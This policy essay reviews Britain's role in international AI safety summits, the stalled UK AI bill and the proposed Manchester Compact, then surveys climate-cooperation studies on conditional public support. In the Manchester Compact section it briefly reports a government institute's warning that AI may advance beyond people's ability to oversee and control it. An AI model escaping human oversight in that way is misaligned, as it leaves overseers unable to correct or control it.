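Narayan, the AI minister, said the aim was to find and fix weaknesses before the systems came into wide use, Computer Weekly reported. This is probably the institute's most practical benefit, though it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from its work, because AI companies have their own teams looking for weaknesses and good commercial reasons to fix them. Seven hours of expert work would also not deter a hostile government.

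### Seoul, May 2024

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit, where sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety policies before the next one. Each policy would explain how the company measured severe risks and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release any model whose risks they could not keep below that level.

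Outsiders could at least check whether each company published its policy on time. Four more companies joined later, and in March 2025, a month after the deadline, the evaluation group METR counted published policies from 12 of the 20. One of these policies, from Elon Musk's xAI, was only a draft.

Nobody can easily check whether a company would stop, because each company sets its own threshold and judges for itself whether it has crossed it. OpenAI's promise is also weakest when competition is close, which is when it matters most, because the company said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

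The companies had also promised to be open about their testing. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking this promise by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without publishing details of its safety tests, but no regulator could act on their complaint. Google said it was keeping its commitments, but acknowledged that it had given the model to the British institute only after releasing it.

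In Seoul, the EU and 27 countries, not including China, agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks in time for the next summit, but that summit ended without any.

### Paris, and a new name for the institute

France and India chaired the third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and gave it a more optimistic tone than the first two, according to the Inquirer's *Thinking machines and unthinking humans* (2025). The American vice-president, JD Vance, announced in a speech there that the Trump administration was interested in AI's opportunities. Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* describes the speech as a sign that American policy was moving away from safety.

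About 60 countries and international bodies, including China, signed a declaration in favour of inclusive and sustainable AI, but Britain and the United States refused. The British government complained that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. It denied following the United States and pointed out that it had signed other agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

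The British explanation is plausible, because the declaration said little about the dangers Britain had put on the agenda at Bletchley Park. Amodei, who had no obvious reason to defend the British government, called the summit a missed opportunity. But Britain had started the summits and was now staying out of the main agreement at one of them, while China had joined it. The fact-checking charity Full Fact warned that Britain was risking its credibility on safe AI. UKAI, a trade body for the industry, welcomed the decision.

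Three days after the summit ended, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, according to Professional Security's *AI safety report*. The institute would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and leave out bias and freedom of speech. In a statement published by the UK Parliament, a minister promised that it would take a leading role in testing models from any country and share its research "with our allies". This sounds narrower than the original hope that the institute would support international governance, since China is not an ally.

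Other governments were making similar changes. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* describes a shift from "safety" to "security" in several places, and in June 2025 the United States removed "safety" from its institute's name. But the British institute has kept working on loss of control, and it warned Burnham about that danger last week.

### New Delhi, February 2026

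India's summit produced the broadest agreement of the four summits, signed by around 90 countries and international organisations, but the commitments were undemanding. The declaration was not binding, and companies promised mainly to share statistics about how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Kratsios also rejected global governance of AI at the summit.

The number of signatories had roughly tripled since Bletchley Park, while the subject had moved from catastrophic harm to access and economic benefits. Governments agree more readily to a document that asks less of them, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of progress on safety. The International AI Safety Report warned the same month that frontier AI was improving faster than governments' ability to regulate it and manage its risks, according to Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments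 risk falling behind accelerating capabilities*.

### The AI bill that never came

Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July repeated the promise but did not include a bill. In November Kyle said that a bill would follow within a year. By the summer of 2025 ministers had put it off until the next session of Parliament. That session began in 2026, and there was still no bill in September, as Heaton (2026) pointed out in *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose*.

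Parliament has become impatient. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI law, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Its chair, Alex Sobel, did not think Britain was unusually far behind, saying in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that nowhere in the world had a legal approach to AI that was fit for purpose.

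Business Quarter reported that the government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators. Ministers still want an international agreement first, and have given no timetable for a law.

People who call for "an AI bill" want different laws. Labour's original promise covered only a few developers. The human rights committee's law would apply to far more organisations, because the committee is concerned with matters such as facial recognition, the profiling of prisoners and people's ability to get redress. Byrne's committee wants a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and a power to stop dangerous releases. Passing any one of these laws could leave supporters of the other two dissatisfied.

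Relations with the United States may partly explain the delay. In September 2025 the two countries signed a technology deal in which they agreed to align their AI policies and develop standards together, and American companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, reports that talks on the deal restarted in February but remain stuck on Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules, while Washington has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes. The British government therefore has good reason to avoid another argument about regulating American companies, although this does not prove that ministers dropped the bill for that reason.

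### The Manchester Compact

Quoting a letter from the AI Security Institute, Burnham told MPs on 30 November that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models. The institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. It also said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

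Burnham's response is the Manchester Compact, and most of its four principles develop promises that governments or companies have already made.

| Principle | Closest earlier promise | What could be new |
|---|---|---|
| People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | Companies' risk thresholds (Seoul) | One standard for all companies |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Companies' promise to publish information about risks (Seoul) | Rapid reports to governments |
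| Independent experts check how developers manage risks | Government testing (Bletchley Park) | Experts who might work inside the laboratories |
| AI serves good purposes and stays out of the wrong hands | General statements at all four summits | Limits on who can get powerful models |

The first principle may be the hardest to satisfy. If nobody can yet prove that safety methods will work on more powerful systems, a company could not honestly promise that people will always be able to step in. It could promise not to build such a system until there is proof, but that would be a much stricter agreement than Burnham has described.

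The last principle could cause trouble with China. Burnham told MPs that developers should concentrate powerful models "in the hands of good actors", according to Byrne's transcript. Many Chinese companies release models for anyone to download, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that such models are difficult to control once released. Strict limits on who may have a model would therefore hurt Chinese companies more than American ones that don't offer their best models for download.

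The AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami this month, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Britain then takes over the presidency and hopes to agree the compact at the Manchester summit, which is scheduled for 27 and 28 November 2027 according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Burnham has also offered the institute's help to other countries, set up a Cabinet committee on AI and discussed the risks with Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind.

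A year is fast for diplomacy, but AI develops faster, and Burnham has accepted that governments may have to start introducing safeguards before the Manchester summit.

The plan is modelled on Gordon Brown's G20 presidency, according to Enikos, citing Politico. In April 2009, during the financial crisis, Brown brought leaders to London, where they agreed to strengthen financial regulation and set up the Financial Stability Board to coordinate it. The board's members agree standards, which national regulators put into law, but the board cannot force countries to do anything.

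This only partly supports Burnham's decision to start with international principles. Britain already had a financial regulator in 2009, so it could apply whatever leaders agreed. It has no equivalent for frontier AI, and would need to pass a law after the summit to give the compact any force at home. Ministers could draft that law during 2027 without deciding its final terms, which would save time whatever happened in Manchester. The leaders of 2009 were also responding to a crisis, with banks failing in several countries at once, whereas most of the danger Burnham describes has yet to happen.

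### Where the United States and China stand

American policy has been fairly consistent since Trump returned to office. The White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 criticised many international bodies for promoting burdensome rules or vague codes of conduct, and said that Chinese companies had influenced some of these bodies. But it also called for American officials to test frontier models for threats to national security. So the administration objects more to foreign institutions governing AI than to governments testing it.

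In September 2026 Burnham told the UN that Britain would use the G20 to push for global AI rules. Stan (2026) reports in *'Rise to this moment'* that Trump rejects such rules. Trump has spoken more favourably of "guardrails", a word Burnham borrowed when describing the compact to MPs. The White House is also urging the G20 not to create new oversight bodies, so Washington seems unlikely to accept more than a list of principles that each country applies in its own way.

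China's stated position is closer to Britain's on substance. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative*, published two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit, called for AI to remain under human control and for governments to develop ways of testing it according to its risks. Xi repeated the point about human control at the White House in September 2026. The Chinese government also says every country has an equal right to develop AI, and opposes exclusive groups that hold others back. It wants the UN to play the main role, and in July 2025 proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai.

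The United States would therefore dislike a British plan that created a new institution, while China would dislike one that a small group of American allies had written. The G20 includes both countries as well as India, Brazil and South Africa, so working through it may help with the Chinese objection. A compact that created no institution and restricted nobody's chips or models could probably satisfy both governments, but it would do little more than the Bletchley Declaration.

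Neither government appears to have published a formal response in the five days since Burnham's announcement at the UN. In the same speech, he presented Britain as a possible bridge and also promoted an AI alliance with the United States (Carter, 2026, *British PM Burnham touts AI alliance with US*), which did not make Britain look neutral.

### What would have happened without Britain

Governments were already doing a lot about AI before the Bletchley Park summit. The European Commission had proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release. President Biden signed an order on AI safety two days before the summit, and the G7 published a code of conduct for AI developers the same day. Most of the leading governments would probably have done something about frontier AI without the summit.

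Britain's strongest claim to credit is for the International AI Safety Report, which it commissioned and staffed. It also deserves much of the credit for China's presence at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, since the other efforts that autumn came from the United States and its allies.

The dates of the companies' safety policies suggest that the Seoul summit made a difference. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, before any summit, and OpenAI followed that December, so these two needed little encouragement. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in roughly the first ten days of February 2025, just as the summit's deadline arrived, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. South Korea shares the credit for that deadline, however, and publishing a policy does not necessarily make a company's models safer.

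Britain's influence on other countries' institutes is harder to judge. The United States announced its own during the Bletchley Park summit, and it had the staff and money to set one up alone. Smaller countries had more to gain from British help and free software. All Tech Is Human calls these institutes the first global institutional model for governing AI. Starting that model was an achievement, even though many of the institutes have no power over companies.

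The EU and California, rather than Britain, introduced binding rules. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The next month, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents, much as companies had promised at the Seoul summit. The summits may have made these laws easier to write by getting companies used to the idea of such requirements. But the EU and California have large markets or leading companies, and had reasons to legislate regardless of what Britain did.

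Britain also seems to have played no part in the talks between the United States and China that produced the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In September 2026, two months before Burnham's announcement, a group of heads of state also called for limits in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Brakel (2026) replied for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, in *We must pressure AI companies*, saying that companies should immediately limit their use of AI to improve AI.

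Supporters' assessments need some caution because many come from British ministers and MPs praising a British institution. Burnham's praise is a little more persuasive than most because he credited a political opponent, Sunak, with founding the institute, which he called a "global asset". Critics mostly accept that the institute is good at its job. They complain that Britain lacks the law or the economic power to make companies act on its expertise, and the record since 2023 supports them.

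Whether the compact succeeds or fails will not show how much credit Britain deserves either. Suppose the chance of a useful agreement in 2027 were 5% without a British campaign and 8% with one. The campaign would very probably fail, even though it had raised the chance by more than half. Conversely, if the superpowers were about to agree anyway, Britain could host a successful summit that made almost no difference.

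### What is binding, and what outsiders have checked

None of the promises made at the four summits is legally binding.

| Promise | Who made it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Very little, because it has no targets |
| Testing before and after release, 2023 | A smaller group of governments and leading AI companies | Whether institutes publish results; companies decide on access |
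| Company safety policies, 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Whether a policy exists, but seldom whether the company follows it |
| Paris declaration, 2025 | About 60 countries and bodies, without Britain or the United States | Very little |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | About 90 countries and bodies | Very little |
| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | Nobody yet | Nothing until there is a text |

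Britain has also signed one binding treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It signed in September 2024, but the treaty binds a country only after ratification. Countries may exempt activities that protect national security. The treaty does not require anyone to test a frontier model or stop building one.

At home, the government intends to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. This would help Britain cope with AI-assisted attacks. Burnham has acknowledged that the bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

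Byrne's committee is collecting evidence on Britain's part in securing a global convention on AI safety in 2027. A convention is usually a treaty, which would bind the countries that ratified it. The government has spoken only of a compact, and has not explained what would happen to a country or company that broke it.

The latest Budget set aside another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office did not say how much of this the AI Security Institute would get.

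Independent checks on AI companies remain patchy. Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had recently blacked out much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham answered that the laboratories themselves were worried and wanted governments to intervene, but did not say whether they had agreed to the four principles. The AI Security Institute is independent of the companies, but it is part of the government, so its published tests cannot show the public whether ministers act on its findings.

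## Does doubt about other countries weaken support for acting?

Public scepticism about international cooperation could help to make it fail. If people doubt that other countries will restrain AI, they may stop supporting restraint at home when it requires sacrifice. Their government would then have less room to make commitments, which would give people abroad more reason to doubt it. In the assurance game described earlier, a country held back only if it thought there was more than a two-thirds chance that its rival would too, so a small increase in doubt could be enough to start a race.

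Doubt about other countries can discourage a government from acting only if people care what other countries do and the government cares what its people think. Researchers have studied both conditions mainly through climate change, where every country benefits from other countries' emissions cuts even if it makes none itself.

### Conditional cooperation in the laboratory

Conditional cooperation means being willing to contribute if others do. *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) measured it among 44 students in Zurich.

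The students played a four-player prisoner's dilemma for money. Each had 20 tokens to keep or invest in a project that paid every member of the group 0.4 tokens for each token invested. An invested token therefore earned the group 1.6 tokens but returned only 0.4 to the student who invested it. If all four invested everything, each finished with 32 tokens, and if nobody invested, each kept 20. A student who kept everything while the other three invested everything finished with 44.

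Each student chose an amount to invest, then filled in a table with the amount they would invest for each possible average contribution by the other three students in their group. One randomly chosen student in each group had to pay according to their table, so careless or boastful answers could cost money. They played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

Half of the students (22) invested more when the others invested more. Thirteen, or about 30%, invested nothing, no matter what the others did. Six invested more as the others' investment rose to about half their tokens, then less as it rose further. Three fitted none of these patterns.

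Only four students matched the others exactly. Most of the conditional cooperators gave a little less, and Fischbacher and colleagues think this helps explain why contributions usually fall when people play such games repeatedly. Suppose the average contribution starts at 10 tokens, and in each later round seven people out of ten match the previous round's average while three give nothing. The average falls to 7, then 4.9, then 3.4, even though most players are willing to cooperate.

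The study had only 44 students, so the share of conditional cooperators could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower in the wider student population. Voters also face a different choice, because they know that a national law will bind everyone else in the country too, while a student who invests gives up money that the others may not match.

### Climate agreements with more members

People prefer climate agreements that more countries have joined. In *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*, a working paper later published as an article in 2013, Bechtel and Scheve (2012) report a conjoint experiment with 8,500 adults in France, Germany, the UK and the US. Each person compared four pairs of agreements, which varied at random in household cost, membership and enforcement, among other things.

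Compared with an agreement among 20 countries, people were 9 percentage points more likely to choose one with 80 and 15 points more likely to choose one with 160. (*A new approach to making climate treaties work* (Jordan, 2013), a Stanford news release, gives the 15 points as the effect of going from 20 countries to 80.) Raising the cost from 0.5% to 1% of national income, or from about £15 to £30 a month for a British household, made people 10 points less likely to choose an agreement. Going from 20 countries to 80 therefore offset most of the effect of doubling the cost.

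The respondents also played a version of the Zurich game, in which they said how much of a gift card they would give another winner, depending on how much that person gave them. Those who matched the other person's generosity more closely were almost twice as sensitive to the number of countries in an agreement. This suggests that some people apply the same sense of fairness to a treaty as to a game with a stranger.

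Others may want an agreement that works. Among people who strongly supported climate cooperation in general, having 160 members instead of 20 added 20 points, compared with 9 among everyone else. Someone who wants emissions to fall has good reason to be disappointed by an agreement that doesn't cover most of them.

According to Jordan, changes to an agreement's design, including wider membership, turned majority opposition into majority support in Britain and two of the other three countries. In the United States, they raised support from 29% to 47%. But a preference for agreements with many members doesn't show that people would want their own country to do nothing if others refused to join.

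### Would people act alone?

When pollsters have asked people directly whether their country should act even if others don't, most have said it should. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, analysed a 2009 survey in which 83% of Britons wanted European countries to do as much as they could about climate change even if other countries did less. The other 17% wanted European countries to do only as much as others did. The question was about European countries as a group, so it doesn't show that 83% would have wanted Britain to act by itself.

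A World Bank poll in 16 countries asked people whether their own country should limit emissions if others reached an agreement, and whether it would have a responsibility to act if they didn't.

| Country | Act whatever others do | Act only if others do | Act only if others don't | Don't act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 96% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| India | 83% | 8% | 6% | 3% |
| Russia | 67% | 19% | 2% | 13% |
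| United States | 73% | 12% | 3% | 13% |
| Average of all 16 | 86% | 8% | 3% | 4% |

Agreeing to a "responsibility" in a poll is easy, so these figures probably overstate support for acting alone. But people who expected climate policy to raise energy prices were at least as willing to support acting alone as those who didn't.

Tingley and Tomz then asked 708 Americans what the United States should do if most other countries raised, maintained or cut their use of fossil fuels. They scored the answers from −100 (a large American increase) to 100 (a large cut). The average was 53 if other countries changed nothing, 64 if they made small cuts and above 70 if they made large ones. If other countries burned more, the average stayed at about 53. Some Americans wanted to do less in response, but about as many wanted to do more to compensate.

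Among individual respondents, 55% gave the same answer in every case, and 23% consistently wanted to follow the other countries in both directions. That 23% is less than half the share of conditional cooperators in Zurich. The national figure may be slightly above 23%, because the sample had too many Democrats and Republicans were somewhat more likely to want to follow others.

These Americans would rather punish a country that broke its word than copy it. In one scenario, a country had said it would use less fossil fuel and then used much more. Only 3% thought the United States should respond by burning more, while 48% wanted to criticise the country publicly and 37% wanted to cut off trade. If the country had signed a treaty, support rose to 59% for public criticism and 51% for cutting off trade. Voters may therefore not support a threat to abandon restraint whenever another country does,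 but they might support trade penalties, which helped the ozone agreement succeed.

### Why the climate studies disagree

The results of two later experiments seem to conflict. For *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer surveyed about 3,000 people each in China and the United States. Before choosing between climate agreements, some respondents learned how much coal other countries were burning. Chinese respondents hardly reacted, although most of them misread the information about China's own coal use. Americans became 12 percentage points less likely to choose the most popular agreement after learning that Britain was burning more coal, but over 75% still chose it.

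Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer conclude that other countries' failures don't seriously weaken public support. Their method makes this hard to tell, because people had to choose between two agreements, and someone who had lost enthusiasm for both might still have picked the same one as before.

Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, avoided this problem by asking 6,000 people in Britain, France and Germany whether they approved of a single policy, a carbon tax. Approval was 53% when people were asked only about their own country and 59% when they were told that other major economies would introduce the tax too. This is good evidence that other countries' actions affect support, but approval was already about nine tenths as high when other countries weren't mentioned.

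The true effect of doubt could be larger, because the first version of the question didn't say that other countries had refused, and some respondents may have assumed that others were already doing something similar. But adding other countries made almost no difference when people read that most experts thought the tax would prevent only a few of the damaging effects of climate change. Foreign participation may therefore not increase support for a policy that people think will do little.

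Bechtel and colleagues also tested how much people would pay. Very high household costs reduced support for a policy by 25 points if other countries were paying very little, and by 21 points if they were paying a lot. So people were more willing to bear a heavy cost when other countries shared it, but the cost itself affected their support much more than whether others shared it.

The results are consistent with each other if most people have a fixed opinion and a minority consider what other countries are doing. Whether that minority matters depends on how popular the policy already is. In the UK AI Compass, 85% of people wanted stronger AI laws, so a large majority would remain even if doubt about other countries reduced support by 15 points. If a policy started with 53% support, a loss of six points would bring it below half. Doubt is therefore most likely to matter for measures that require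 large sacrifices or divide the public, such as giving up the most powerful AI and letting China take the lead, on which Britons were almost evenly split in 2024.

### Underestimating other people

People may also be too pessimistic about each other. In 2021 and 2022, interviewers for the Gallup World Poll asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. They also asked them to guess how many out of 100 others in their country would do so. Worldwide, 69% said they would give the money, but the average guess was 43. The average guess was too low in every country.

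For each percentage point higher that people guessed the share of others willing to pay to be, they were 0.46 points more likely to be willing themselves. If the guess caused the willingness, correcting the whole 26-point error would raise willingness by about 12 points. But the cause could run the other way, because people who are willing to pay may assume that others are like them.

Some experimental evidence suggests that beliefs about others affect people's support for acting. When researchers told people how many of their fellow citizens already behave in climate-friendly ways and think that others should, they became more willing to act on climate change and more supportive of climate policies. The effect was strongest among people who doubted that global warming was real or dangerous.

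The real gap may be smaller than 26 points. Telling an interviewer that you would give up 1% of your income doesn't commit you to paying it, and some of the 69% would probably change their minds if they had to pay. The people who guessed 43% may have been allowing for this.

These guesses were also about people in the same country, whereas Ipsos asked about countries working together. Someone could be far too pessimistic about ordinary Americans and Chinese people and still be right about their governments. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, international safety rules written by governments were fairly popular in both countries, which might surprise Britons. Telling them might make them feel less alone in wanting such rules, but it would be misleading to present the finding as a sign that the American and Chinese governments were about to agree.

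### Does public doubt hold governments back?

Even if doubt reduces public support, governments may have other reasons for not acting. Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that conflict within countries explains climate policy better than fear of free riding. Climate policy creates winners and losers at home, such as wind-power companies and coal miners, and what a government does depends on which side is stronger. They point out that governments have adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries were doing and whether a treaty existed to deal with free riders.

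After President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, the European Union went ahead with a carbon market. If fear of free riding had been decisive, Europe would probably have held back. Bush's complaint that the protocol asked too little of developing countries sounds like conditional cooperation, but it was also a convenient argument for American industries that didn't want to cut emissions. Aklin and Mildenberger acknowledge that both theories often predict the same behaviour, so such cases seldom settle which is right.

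The two explanations can also work together. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer note that other countries' inaction can strengthen interest groups that oppose climate policy, because it lets them complain of unfair competition. An AI company could likewise argue against a safety law by warning that China would not obey it. That argument might persuade ministers even if most voters still wanted the law.

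Doubtful voters do not seem to be what is holding British ministers back from introducing an AI bill. Large majorities want stronger laws, so a lack of public support cannot explain the delay, though pressure from companies or from Washington could.

Ministers' wish for an international agreement first may also make it harder to win support abroad. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* reports three experiments in ten countries with high carbon emissions. Governments' pledges increased public support in other countries for ambitious policies only when they were unconditional. If the same is true of AI, a British promise to legislate once others agree would do little to encourage them.

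### What might be different about AI

To find out whether doubt about rivals weakens support for AI rules, researchers would have to vary whether those rivals take part. The main AI surveys have not done this. Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary whether the United States or China had agreed to the international rules, nor did Zhang and Dafoe vary whether China would cooperate. Applying the climate results to AI is therefore largely guesswork, and people might react differently for at least three reasons.

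Military rivalry could make support for acting on AI depend more on what other countries do than support for cutting emissions does. A country that races ahead in AI while others hold back might become able to defeat them in a war, whereas one that burns more coal while others cut back usually gains only some economic advantage. Americans could therefore be much less willing to restrain AI alone than to cut emissions alone. Britons might be less worried about falling behind, since Britain isn't close to building the most powerful systems, though they might still worry about an ally falling behind.

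Cheating is also harder to detect in AI development than in coal use. People might doubt that China was keeping to an AI agreement it had joined, so its participation might raise support less than it would for a climate agreement. Independent inspectors could help, since Bechtel and Scheve found that people preferred climate agreements monitored by an independent commission to ones in which governments monitored themselves. Tough penalties might not help, because large fines made agreements less popular in all four countries surveyed. Small fines made them more popular in France and Germany but made no clear difference in Britain or the United States.

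The third difference is who pays. A carbon tax raises household bills, whereas a law that makes AI companies test their models would cost the companies first and the public only indirectly, perhaps through slower growth or later access to products. People who don't expect to pay may care less whether foreigners share the cost. But the companies are few and rich, so they can organise against the law more easily than millions of taxpayers could. If Aklin and Mildenberger are right, the companies' opposition could matter more than what the public thinks of China.

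An experiment could answer part of this question fairly cheaply. Researchers could describe the same British AI law to three randomly chosen groups, telling one that the United States and China had adopted similar rules, another that they had refused to, and the third nothing about other countries. With about 1,100 people in each group, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference, the size of the effect on the carbon tax. They could then repeat the experiment with a law that would noticeably raise prices or delay new medicines, since support for a law with no obvious drawbacks might hardly depend on what other countries do.
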